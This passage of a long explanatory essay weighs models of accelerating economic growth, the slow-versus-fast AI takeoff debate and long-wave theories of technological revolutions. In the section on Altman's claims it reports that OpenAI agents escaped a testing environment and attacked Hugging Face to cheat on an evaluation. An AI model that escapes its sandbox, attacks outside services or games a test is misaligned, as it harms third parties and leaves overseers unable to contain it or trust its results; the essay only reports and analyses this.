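For more than thirty years the formula predicted population well, and when it erred, it was too low. In 1987 Umpleby published an update in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, notes that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the supposed doomsday. *End of the world in 2026?* points out that population clearly diverged from the curve only around 2000. By 2020 the formula required growth of 14 percent a year, while actual growth was about 1 percent.

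The cause of the failure, slowing population growth, had appeared much earlier. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved. In Kremer's loop, extra output leads to extra people, but as countries grew richer, parents had fewer children. Women averaged 5 children each in the early 1950s and 2.5 in the late 2010s. One explanation Roodman cites is that better technology made education more valuable, so parents spent more on each child and had fewer children. According to *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026), yearly births peaked at 146 million in 2012 and had fallen to 132 million by 2025, and the UN expects world population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

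For about 25 years after growth began to slow, the total population still matched or exceeded the forecast, so anyone who checked only the totals would have concluded that the formula was working. A long-run curve can therefore fit well up to the present even though the process it describes has already ended.

### Roodman's model of world output

Population growth has stopped accelerating, but output may now be the better measure, because it is a better guide to how much a society can spend on research. Output growth has also slowed less. Roodman, who was then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, fitted a hyperbolic model to estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His main series, in 1990 dollars, runs from 10,000 BC, when about 4 million people living on the equivalent of $400 a year each produced $1.6 billion, to 2019, when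 output was $73.6 trillion.

Earlier writers had drawn smooth curves through such data. Roodman wanted to include the plagues, wars and lucky inventions that make growth uneven, so he borrowed a kind of mathematics that economists use to price financial options. In his model, growth at each instant has three parts: one that rises with the size of the economy, a constant that allows for decay, and a random shock. Each shock changes the size of the economy and so affects all later growth, which means an epidemic can delay economic takeoff by centuries and an early invention can bring it forward.

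He then chose the parameters that made the actual history most probable. He estimated the scale effect *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means the growth rate rises by nearly half each time output doubles. When he simulated 10,000 alternative histories, actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

In Roodman's fitted model, infinite output is practically certain, although he had hoped that randomness would make it merely possible. Starting from 2019, the median date is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way, and the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. The range reflects how precisely the data determine the median, but not the possibility that the model has the wrong form.

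Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to data up to a given date and checking how well it predicted the next observation. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95 percent of the simulations that started from 1700. The observations for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, while all four since 1990 were low in the simulated range. If the model were correct, its errors would be randomly scattered. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier record would suggest.

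By a rough calculation, output on a smooth hyperbolic curve with *B* at 0.55 and 28 years left would have been growing by about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. The recent doubling in 19 years is well short of that, at 3.7 percent a year. Starting from the lower rate with the same *B* moves the date from 2047 to about 2069. In the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one participant objected that Roodman's model leaves out the tendency of fast periods to follow fast ones and slow periods to follow slow ones, and guessed that allowing for this would delay the date by at least 20 to 40 years.

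Roodman does not believe output will become infinite. Innovations take time to spread, and a model that includes this delay predicts very large output instead of infinite output. When he added natural resources that production uses up, simulated output soared and then collapsed. He takes this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks and could shoot up or crash.

Roodman's more lasting point is that economic theory can explain accelerating growth more easily than steady growth of 2 percent a year. The standard growth model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, produces steady growth because Solow assumed that technology improves at a constant rate. If technology instead depends on how much people invest in it, as capital does, growth in such models typically speeds up or dies away. This can happen even when each new idea is harder to find than the last. Charles Jones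 suggested that population growth keeps income growth steady, but Roodman notes that US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s while income growth hardly changed.

Anyone who expects steady growth to continue has to account for that, but it doesn't make 2047 likely. Output has been growing steadily for longer than most people have been alive, and a theory that can't explain this is incomplete.

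### Hanson's separate growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson looked at much the same record and saw a few long periods of steady growth with jumps between them. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted two models to world output over two million years. The first was a sum of four exponential curves. The second, which he preferred, combined three curves and allowed each change of mode to be sharp or gradual, depending on how far the new way of producing replaced the old or worked alongside it.

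| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, preferred model |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, from about 1730 | 58 years | not needed |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

In the preferred model, farming displaced hunting abruptly, which makes sense because they competed for land and labour. Industry came in gradually, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better farm tools. The simple sum had an average error of 1.8 percent, against 10 percent for the best hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004. However, the sum also had more parameters to adjust.

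Each of Hanson's modes grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If the next jump is similar, world output would double every one to three weeks, and he estimated that the change would probably come within a century. In a revised version from December 2000, he put the doubling time in days. These forecasts rest on only two or three past transitions, so they are little more than illustrations.

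The preferred model put the midpoint of the change to industrial growth in 2020, when growth should have been 5.7 percent a year, about halfway between the farming and industrial rates. Actual growth was well below that. Hanson had warned that dates were the model's weak point. With data only up to 1900, the same model gave almost the same industrial doubling time but put the midpoint in 2060.

Hanson's account is more useful on how to recognise a new mode of growth. A faster mode would start as a part of the old economy too small to affect the total, but already growing at the rate the whole economy would later reach. His example is science, where the number of journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. An observer in 1750 would have learned more about future growth from counting journals than from measuring output.

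Computer hardware, which was doubling every one to two years when Hanson wrote, is an obvious candidate today for the source of a new growth mode. But he points out that many things grow faster than the economy for a while, and nearly all slow down once the size of the economy limits them. We would therefore see fast growth in computing whether or not a new mode was coming.

Output figures would give little warning of a new growth mode. Hanson worked through a case in which a mode that doubles output every 2.3 weeks first has a noticeable effect in 2041. That year it raises the growth rate by 6 percent of its previous value, for instance from 4 to 4.24 percent, which any statistician would dismiss as noise. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040. Steady growth today is therefore evidence against Roodman's curve, on which the growth rate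 should already be rising, but almost none against Hanson's modes.

### Kurzweil and the choice of milestones

Ray Kurzweil applies the idea to all of evolution in his law of accelerating returns. He argues that each stage, first in biology and then in technology, produces tools that speed up the next. As evidence, he plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer and shows that the gaps between them shrink at a regular rate.

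The weakness of this argument is that the curve depends on which milestones someone chooses. François Meyer, who proposed a similar law in 1947, relied on four upswings in human history, which he dated to 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and 1750. The intervals between them shrink, but a historian who added the invention of writing or the fall of Rome would get a different curve. The biologist PZ Myers criticised Kurzweil's choice of milestones in 2009, though Kurzweil had already plotted lists from fifteen other sources in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and found the same pattern.

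Using more lists removes Kurzweil's bias, but not any bias that all the lists share. People remember recent events in more detail, so a list written in any century would probably show milestones becoming more frequent towards that century. Output and population estimates are better evidence, because nobody has to decide which events were important.

### Poor data and a single change of phase

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued that the estimates for the distant past are too poor to show whether growth accelerated smoothly. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population atlas supplies many of the early numbers, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often" (quoted by Roodman). The first doubling in the list above, from the year 0 to 1000, implies growth of 0.07 percent a year. But it is quite possible that the true figure for the year 0 was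 half the estimate, in which case growth was twice as fast, or double the estimate, in which case there was no growth at all.

For most of history, economists estimate output by multiplying population by an income close to subsistence. Any error in the population figures carries over into output, so the output series does not provide a separate check.

Garfinkel leaned towards a rival account in which the nature of growth changed once, during the Industrial Revolution. Before then, according to this account, economies grew mainly through new crops, more farmland and wider trade. Plants supplied nearly all their energy, as food, fodder or firewood, which limited how much each person could produce. Coal removed that limit, and science made invention continuous. Many economic historians, including Joel Mokyr, describe such a break.

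The strongest evidence for a break is that it happened in Britain rather than China. If population drove invention, China should have been well ahead, since it had roughly thirty times as many people. Yet it made little technological progress in the eighteenth century, and most of the key inventions came from Britain. Defenders of Kremer can reply that his theory concerns the world as a whole, because ideas eventually spread, and was never meant to predict which country would go first. But if institutions, wages or coal could hold back the most populous country for centuries, they may have mattered more than population for the world as well.

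Crawford answers that the Industrial Revolution followed a long buildup. English farming had been improving for at least a century, London had been growing since the mid-1500s, and printing dates from the 1400s. Newer estimates of British growth also make the revolution look more gradual than it once did. This evidence counts against a sudden break around 1760, but a change of phase could have taken two centuries, and one that slow would be hard to distinguish from smooth acceleration.

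Romer's calculation leaves no doubt that growth is far faster than it was a thousand years ago, but the data cannot settle much more than that, including whether growth has been accelerating all along or changed once. The answer affects what we should expect in the future. If growth has been accelerating all along, the last fifty years are probably a pause. If it changed once, steady growth is normal for industrial economies, and ancient history gives us no particular reason to expect another jump. Garfinkel preferred the single break, but for reasons outside the figures, which he thought left everyone largely ignorant.

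### Machines in place of people

Falling fertility broke the loop because extra output no longer produced extra people. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that output could hardly double in much less than 10 to 20 years without radical changes in fertility, but adds that this limit might not hold if machine intelligence can substitute for human labour. Extra output would then produce more machines, which would produce more ideas, which would raise output again. This loop would also run faster, since raising and training a researcher takes more than twenty years, while a factory can make computers by the thousand. Roodman regards AI as the most plausible route to another economic explosion for much the same reason.

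This reply defends the mechanism but not the forecasts. Roodman's date of 2047 is based on a record in which people did the inventing. If machines have to take over before growth can speed up again, the date depends on when they can do researchers' work and whether any task that still needs a person holds back the rest. Estimates of population or output in 5000 BC don't help predict either.

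## The case that a slow takeoff has begun

Machines could take over research gradually, starting with a small part of it. On this view, a takeoff can unfold over years, and present AI systems are its first stage. They are still too small a part of the economy to noticeably change its overall figures, but they are growing fast enough to do so later.

### Why weaker systems should come first

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, so before anyone builds an AI that transforms the economy, someone will probably have built a slightly less capable one. That earlier AI would already be useful enough to raise growth almost as much. The same reasoning applies to the AI before it, so the effects should build up over time.

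Investors have reason to fund AI systems of intermediate power. Christiano argued that if a company could raise a certain sum to train a system capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worth raising half as much to train one that could transform the world, and collecting enormous profits in the meantime. He also expected AI that is mediocre at improving AI to arrive before AI that is great at it. Adoption should speed up in stages too, because moderately powerful systems would spread faster than today's but more slowly than very powerful ones.

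The essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares a slow takeoff to Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher than the next but nobody would want to ski down. It reports Tom Davidson's estimate that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them.

Yudkowsky accepts that weaker versions come first but denies that their effects must be nearly as large. He argues that chimpanzees have perhaps 95 percent of the human brain's design but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. He adds that no one launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Christiano answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky replies that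 this is a reason to expect AI to differ from evolution, but not to expect any particular smooth curve.

Even if Christiano is right, his argument doesn't tell us when the build-up starts. The claim that it has already started needs separate evidence.

### Altman's claims and how they have fared

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is the best-known person to claim that a slow takeoff has begun. He wrote in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" that "the takeoff has started". He based this partly on his observations that hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT every day, that AI agents had begun to do real intellectual work such as programming, and that most people had quickly got used to these changes.

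He also wrote that scientists reported being two or three times as productive as before. This is weaker evidence, since people are poor judges of their own productivity. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes Robin Hanson's objection that scientists' wages should have risen to match if their output had really doubled or tripled. Wages can lag behind productivity for years, so Hanson's point doesn't refute the claim, but the reports alone don't establish it either.

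From these observations Altman inferred that progress had begun to feed on itself. AI was helping researchers to build better AI, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and its revenue was paying for more data centres. He then made several forecasts:

- 2026 would likely bring systems that can find novel insights.
- 2027 might bring robots that can do tasks in the real world.
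- One person would be able to get much more done in 2030 than in 2020.
- Intelligence and energy would become abundant in the 2030s, and the cost of intelligence would eventually fall close to the cost of electricity.

Only the first prediction has reached its date, and in mathematics it looks correct. *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), an October interview, covers OpenAI's internal experiments in proving results about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The same month, in "Sharing AI progress in mathematics", OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes claim. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors.

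Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, but outsiders can check a Lean proof. A larger problem is that Altman never defined a "novel insight", so he could have claimed success for a much smaller result. Mathematics, unlike most sciences, also needs no laboratory, clinical trial or factory. A system that proves theorems shows that capability has risen, but defenders of the ordinary-progress view never denied that invention could be fast.

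Altman's forecast about robots is not yet due. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* (2026) overstates it, saying he predicted that such robots would be commonplace by 2027, when he wrote only that they might arrive. When OpenAI launched the video app Sora in September 2025, he also suggested that creativity might be about to go through a "Cambrian explosion", but OpenAI shut the app down in 2026.

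In July 2026 Altman went further, saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that OpenAI agents had recently escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group replied that the agents had been pursuing a task set by people, not goals of their own, and that OpenAI could still shut them down. Altman also said that AI had followed an exponential curve with no single defining moment, but in the same interview he called the present a decisive period in which the curve could go either way.

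The July statement added a stronger word but no new testable forecast. Altman also had a commercial reason to make it, because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage* (2026). Investors will pay more for a company at the start of a takeoff, and regulators have less reason to interfere with a gentle one. In February 2025 he had written that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment in AI to stop. None of this makes him wrong, and his forecast for 2026 has held up better than many sceptics would have expected. But his claims deserve weight to the extent that others can check them, and nobody can check the claim that we are "in the singularity" until he says what evidence would disprove it.

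### A curve with no visible turning point

Altman describes progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical looking forward and flat looking back. The writer Kevin Kelly made a similar point in 2006, but as a criticism of Ray Kurzweil.

If something doubles every two years, it was one thirty-second of its present size ten years ago and will be thirty-two times as large in ten years. The same would have been true in 1975 or 1995. A graph scaled to the latest value therefore always shows a long flat stretch and then a steep climb that ends today. The point where the climb seems to begin is an artefact of the scale, and it moves later each time the graph is redrawn with new data. Kelly concluded in "The Singularity Is Always Near", an essay for The Technium, that an exponential curve will always seem to shoot up to infinity "just about now".

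Kurzweil's chart of milestones has a similar problem. Its axis shows years before the present on a logarithmic scale, so the last ten years get as much room as the ninety before them. Kelly pointed out that any chart of this kind puts a singularity at the present, no matter when someone draws it.

Kelly's argument explains why people living through a takeoff might notice nothing special. It also undermines the claim that the takeoff began recently, since no date on an exponential curve is a better starting point than any other. Computing was already getting cheaper at a rapid and fairly steady rate in 1975, so by this reasoning Altman's announcement could have come fifty years earlier.

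Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, answered that he had never meant a point of infinity. His metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past from outside. This defines the singularity by how far ahead people can predict, rather than by the shape of the curve. Altman borrowed the same image when he wrote that we are "past the event horizon", but it fits awkwardly with his essay, which goes on to make separate forecasts for each of the next two years.

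Kelly's argument has two limits. First, it applies only to exponential growth, whereas Altman also expects the rate of progress to keep rising. If it does, doubling times will shorten, which people can measure. Second, something can change smoothly and still cross a threshold. A reader of Kelly's newsletter made this objection using phase transitions, such as water freezing as the temperature falls steadily.

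Yudkowsky's example is a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size over 10,000 generations, but at 1.001 it grows about 22,000-fold. A tiny difference therefore determines whether the reaction dies out or explodes. AI that improves AI might have a similar threshold. If it does, people living through the growth could look for that threshold, but the growth curve itself would not show it.

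### Gradual capability, sudden output

AI could also improve gradually for years and still affect output suddenly. One participant in the discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast* imagined AI worth $9 billion a year, doubling annually, in a world economy of $100 trillion. If AI simply adds to everything else, and everything else stays flat, the growth it causes looks like this:

| Year | Value of AI | Growth in world output that year |
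|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.3 trillion | 0.1 percent |
| 8 | $2.3 trillion | 1.1 percent |
| 10 | $9.2 trillion | 4.4 percent |
| 12 | $37 trillion | 16 percent |
| 14 | $147 trillion | 42 percent |

This counts as a slow takeoff because output more than doubles between years 10 and 14 without ever doubling in a single year. But for the first seven of the 14 years, AI adds less than 0.6 percentage points to annual growth.

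In a long reply, apparently written by Christiano, he raises his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent. Almost all of that probability now lies in cases close to the boundary between slow and fast, and he puts the chance of a truly abrupt leap below 10 percent. He gives several reasons why the process should be slower than simple addition implies. People and AI produce more together than separately, so AI should affect output before it can replace anyone. Developers need computers and large experiments as well as researchers, and doubling the number of researchers does not double the speed of research. However, almost all AI systems may end up working on AI research, although few people do, so progress could speed up while AI is still a small part of the economy.

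Yudkowsky doubts that weaker AI would raise output much, because law and bureaucracy hold growth back more than a lack of intelligence does. Perfect machine translation would not remove restrictions on trade and migration, and designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would hardly bring it to patients sooner. He also expects prototypes to be far ahead of anything on sale, as the OpenAI model that wrote the mathematics manuscripts may be. Growth figures would then give little warning. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo also objects to using output as a measure.

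### How often technologies have jumped

Past technologies offer some evidence on whether progress tends to be smooth. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends, including the speed of Atlantic crossings and the power of explosives. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a machine's performance had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it had made 100 years of progress in five and was 95 years ahead of the earlier trend.

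Ten events put at least one trend more than a century ahead, a clear departure from its past. They included the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and nuclear weapons. Of the 38 trends, 12 (about a third) contained such a jump, but the researchers treat this share as an upper limit because they had looked for trends likely to jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately surveyed 50 technologies and found big jumps in 12. Its author guessed that a third of those would survive a more thorough investigation, which would leave 4 in 50.

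Computing was among the smoother areas. Between 1984 and 2018, the rating of the best chess program never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress at once. Telecommunications capacity had no such jump either, nor did image recognition accuracy when AlexNet, the neural network that set off the modern AI boom, won a major competition in 2012. This favours Christiano's view, although two AI trends are a very small sample.

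The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic shows how smooth progress can cause a jump in crossing speed. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) notes that the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly that of the fastest liners a few years later. It could fly only hundreds of feet. Over the next sixteen years aeroplanes gained both speed and range, but liners still held the record, though they were getting faster only gradually, because no aeroplane could fly the 1,600 or so miles without stopping. When one did, in 1919, it crossed at about four times the record speed for a liner. People could have foreseen the jump by tracking aeroplanes' speed and range separately, but not from crossing times alone. AI's effect on output might jump in the same way if it stays small until systems become reliable enough to work without supervision.

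Grace also found that sudden jumps and lasting changes in the rate of progress tend to occur together. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change of rate, and in fourteen of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a lasting change in a technology's rate of progress usually begins with a visible jump, which counts somewhat against a takeoff that starts unnoticed. However, the study covered single technologies, and the world economy combines so many that a jump in one may not be visible in the total.

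### Whether "gradual" rules anything out

A claim that progress is gradual means little if people can choose how to measure it afterwards. Yudkowsky predicts that, after even the most sudden takeoff, someone will find earlier systems that foreshadowed it. Similarly, the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction was almost able to do so an hour earlier.

Someone who wants to call a technology gradual can probably find a curve or a unit that makes it look so, as AI Impacts' own cases show. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which fits the records of British warships better. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in energy per kilogram, but they were not clearly an advance in explosive power per dollar.

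As Quiroz-Gutierrez observes, people can treat each new AI ability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. They could do the same if progress were ordinary, so a growing list of abilities does not show which view is right. The remedy is to choose the measure beforehand. Christiano did this when he specified doublings of world output, so his prediction can be shown to be wrong, but Altman has not named a measure.

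### Gradual and gentle

Mowshowitz accepts for the sake of argument that a takeoff has started, but objects to the word "gentle". Altman reassures readers that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz replies that people did these things in 1000 BC too, so Altman is saying little more than that people will still be alive.

Mowshowitz also thinks Altman's main reason for calm, that people adapt to new tools, fails once AI stops being a tool. In chess, computers overtook people, but for a while a person and a computer together could still beat a computer alone. Eventually the person added nothing. If other work goes the same way, there may be no new jobs for people to move into, because AI would do those better too. Altman admits that whole classes of jobs will disappear, and he says a good outcome depends on first solving alignment, which means getting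 AI systems to do what people really want. But he does not explain how to solve it, and Mowshowitz considers that the hardest part.

Daily life has stayed much the same while AI has improved enormously, which supports Altman's view that the change will be gentle. This is reasonable evidence about systems that still need people to direct them, but much weaker evidence about systems that don't, which Altman expects within years. The economic argument for a slow takeoff doesn't require the change to be gentle. Christiano thought very powerful AI would arrive in a world where strange things were already happening, but he didn't promise that people would find it manageable.

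### Where the predictions differ

Over the next few years a slow takeoff and ordinary progress could produce almost the same output figures. Further ahead, they lead to different expectations:

- **Revenue.** In a slow takeoff, the value of what AI produces keeps multiplying two or three times a year, from billions of dollars to trillions. If progress is ordinary, it levels off as the easy uses run out and the rest have to wait for firms to reorganise.
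- **Growth.** In a slow takeoff, world output growth rises far above anything in its history. On the ordinary-progress view, income per person in leading economies goes on growing at about 2 percent a year.
- **Adoption.** Christiano expects the delay between invention and widespread use to shrink as systems become more capable. The history of factory electrification suggests that reorganisation will take decades however good the technology becomes.
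- **Research.** AI's help with research should make AI improve faster and faster. If progress is ordinary, that help mostly makes up for new ideas becoming harder to find, as growing numbers of researchers have done until now. The laboratories' figures on how much of their research AI does bear on this.

Revenue is probably the most useful of these for now, because it should rise well before total output does. The reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast* also uses revenue, arguing that a slow takeoff is very likely if AI revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars before AI can transform the economy outright. If AI keeps proving theorems but its revenue levels off near that of today's software industry, Altman's forecasts of capability could all come true without any takeoff.

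## Production revolutions and long waves in futures studies

Economists debating a slow takeoff mostly look a few years or decades ahead. Some writers in futures studies consider longer periods and treat computing and biotechnology as parts of a single process that is still far from finished. The two most detailed accounts come from the historian Leonid Grinin and his colleagues, who compare the present with the coming of farming, and from the economist Carlota Perez, who compares it with the railways and mass production. Both expect disappointing results for a long period midway through the process, so on their accounts steady growth since the 1970s is not evidence against a transformation.

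### The cybernetic revolution

Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2017), in *Forthcoming Kondratieff wave, Cybernetic Revolution, and global ageing*, divide history by how people produce what they need. They count three production revolutions, each with the same three phases. New methods appear in the initial phase, spread and improve in the middle phase, and mature in the final phase through a second burst of invention.

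| Phase | Farming | Industry | Cybernetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 12,000–9,000 years ago | 15th–16th centuries | 1950s–1990s |
| Middle | 9,000–5,500 years ago | 17th–early 18th centuries | 1990s–2030s |
| Final | 5,500–3,500 years ago | 1730–1830s | 2030s or 2040s to 2070s |

In the theory of production revolutions, the industrial revolution starts with better ships, water-driven machinery and the division of labour in workshops, and what most people call the Industrial Revolution is only its final phase.

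The third revolution takes its name from cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Its initial phase produced automation, synthetic materials and, above all, electronic computing and communication. In the current phase, computing and communication have spread through personal computers, mobile phones and the internet. The final phase should bring wide use of self-regulating systems, which Grinin and his co-authors define as systems that respond to feedback from their surroundings in a pre-programmed and intelligent way, with little or no human input. Satellites, medical ventilators and share-trading programs already qualify. AI is one kind, but the term also covers partly living systems, such as an artificial organ grown from tissue and fitted with biosensors. Computing and biotechnology belong to the same revolution because biotechnology will extend the methods of control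 that came from computing to living things.

They also use the middle phase to explain why innovation has seemed slow in recent decades. They argue that rich countries cannot keep pulling further ahead of poor ones, and that new technologies cannot spread widely until political institutions adapt, which usually takes a crisis. In 2017 they expected growth in poorer economies to weaken by about 2020–2025 and international tension to rise. Tension has risen, but such a general forecast had a good chance of coming true.

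### Why medicine should come first

The final phase of the Industrial Revolution began in one narrow industry, cotton. When weavers became more productive, spinners could not keep up, and inventors looked for ways to mechanise spinning. Their solutions set off a much wider wave of invention because coal, simple steam engines and many mechanical devices were already available. Grinin and colleagues expect one or two branches of medicine to set off a similar wave in the 2030s or 2040s. As populations age and workforces shrink, treatments that keep people healthy should find a very large market. Medicine also draws on most of the other fields they consider promising. They call the whole group MANBRIC, for medical, additive (3D printing), nano-, bio-, robotic, information and cognitive technologies.

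They expect the breakthrough to be a rapidly growing ability to repair and alter the human body, with replacement organs, less invasive operations and perhaps changes to the genome. These techniques would come into common use two or three decades after the first steps.

Their evidence comes mostly from patents. Between 1985 and 2014, applications in medicine, pharmaceuticals and biotechnology grew faster than applications overall. Together with computing, these fields caught up with the four that had led in 1985, such as electrical machinery and machine tools. But fields chosen because they led in a given year tend to lose ground afterwards, whichever fields replace them. Patents also show where inventors are active, but they provide little evidence of whether the inventions regulate themselves.

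Grinin and his co-authors would recognise the final phase by a steep rise in the number, complexity and autonomy of self-regulating systems, and by their spread from machines and software into medicine, farming and the environment. They set no threshold for any of these signs. Harper (2026), in *The Cybernetic Revolution*, a review of the same writers' 2024 book, reports a further distinction between self-regulating systems, which control a particular function, and self-managing ones, which can also manage themselves. By the stricter standard of self-management, a car's navigation system is only an early example, and no system is yet fully autonomous.

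Recent AI fits the timetable poorly. Harper describes a slowdown in technological development that lasts until the mid-2030s, but AI systems already write software and prove theorems with little human help. They fit the definition of a self-regulating system, but they arrived earlier than the timetable predicts and from outside medicine. In the second part of *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Grinin, Grinin and Grinin thought it unclear whether ChatGPT was a revolution or one more leap in information technology. They considered it optimistic to expect generative AI to add even 1 percent to world output in ten years, against a Goldman Sachs estimate of 7 percent. They suspected that much of the excitement served to raise share prices, as it had earlier with nanotechnology. If AI's effect on output is still that small in 2034, the result will be consistent with both their timetable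 and ordinary progress. A gain near 7 percent would be much harder to reconcile with a slowdown.

The dates depend partly on a claim by Grinin and his co-authors that the phases of every era keep the same relative lengths, so the end of the present phase should be predictable from earlier eras. If the initial phase ran from 1955 to 1995, the proportions of the industrial era (170 years, then 130) would end the middle phase in about 2026. The proportions of the farming era give about 2029 with the simplified dates in the 2017 article, 2042 with the dates in the table above, and 2022 with the revised ones in Harper's review. Even if eras must keep the same proportions, the estimates therefore span two decades. Grinin and Grinin (2023), in *Technologies*, wrote that the middle phase had already finished but still expected the final one to start in the 2030s, which leaves a gap of several years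 between the two phases.

### Perez's technological revolutions

Perez counts five technological revolutions since 1771. Each lasts about half a century and starts with an event that shows what a new technology can do. Ford's Model T began the age of oil and mass production in 1908, and Intel's microprocessor began the age of information technology in 1971.

Every revolution then goes through the same sequence, which Technology Magazine's *What is Carlota Perez's Deployment Framework* (2026) summarises. During installation, speculators pay for new infrastructure, causing asset bubbles and growing inequality. A financial crash brings the turning point, when governments come under pressure to regulate and to steer money back towards useful production. In deployment, the technology spreads through the whole economy and growth is broad and stable, until markets are saturated and the next revolution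 begins. The clearest case is mass production, in which car makers and the stock market boomed in the 1920s, the crash of 1929 led to depression and new regulation, and the long boom came after the Second World War.

Paul David blamed the delayed benefits of electric motors on old factories and a shortage of engineers, whereas Perez sees the main obstacle in finance and government. If she is right, even a mature, cheap and well-understood technology can fail to bring benefits for political reasons.

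Perez is cautious about biotechnology. In an interview with strategy+business, she said she "could guess" that the next wave would involve biotechnology, bioelectronics, nanotechnology and new materials, but that these were still in gestation, like the transistor in the 1950s. The transistor was more than twenty years old when the microprocessor appeared, so by this comparison decades of progress in biotechnology would not show that its own revolution had begun. Someone would have to make a product that did for biology what the microprocessor did for electronics, and Perez gives no rule for recognising it at the time. Cheap DNA sequencing could be that product or a forerunner. It could also belong to the present revolution, since her 2002 book, *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, lists computer-aided biotechnology among the technologies of the information age.

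### Proposals for a sixth wave

Perez's theory of revolutions builds on an older idea. In the 1920s the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratieff described economic waves lasting 50 to 60 years. He observed that important inventions cluster in the downswing but are widely used only in the next upswing. Joseph Schumpeter turned this into a theory of waves driven by clusters of innovation. Many of his successors think the world is near the end of the fifth wave, and that a sixth will start in the 2020s or 2030s with its own group of technologies.

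Long-wave theorists disagree about what will drive the sixth wave. Leo Nefiodow has argued since the 1990s that it will centre on health, in a broad sense that includes psychological and spiritual well-being. Grinin and his co-authors agree on health but expect commercial medicine to drive the wave, and think it will merge with the final phase of their cybernetic revolution. Others propose genomics, robotics, AI and nanotechnology.

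The most widely used list consists of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, or NBIC. Its best-known statement is the US report *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (Roco and Bainbridge, 2002). According to CNET, the report came out of a December 2001 workshop for people from government, universities and industry. Roco and Bainbridge expected that a concentrated effort could unite the four fields in the early decades of the century and, with proper attention to ethics and social needs, bring "a tremendous improvement" in human abilities, national productivity and the quality of life. CNET noted at the time that some critics doubted such promises could ever become reality.

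Productivity is the easiest of these to check, and by Robert Gordon's estimates its growth slowed after the internet boom. Some of the convergence did happen in laboratories. A US intelligence research agency put $100 million into a project to learn how the brain computes and apply the results to machine learning. The project's researchers cut a cubic millimetre of brain into about 25,000 slices and took some 125 million photographs to reconstruct around 100,000 cells and a billion connections. But the language models that a billion people have since come to use were trained on text rather than on maps of the brain.

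Nanotechnology's largest contribution may have been to computer chips. Grinin, Grinin and Grinin, in the first part of *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), trace chip processes from 180–130 nanometres around 2000 to 3 nanometres in 2023, though these figures now serve more as names for chip generations than as measurements. So the fields have helped one another, but the most visible gains in what people can do have come through phones and software, with little change to bodies or brains. Roco and Bainbridge wrote "could" and attached conditions, so it is hard to call them wrong, but the improvement in productivity they hoped for has not appeared in the twenty-four years since.

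### The statistical evidence for long waves

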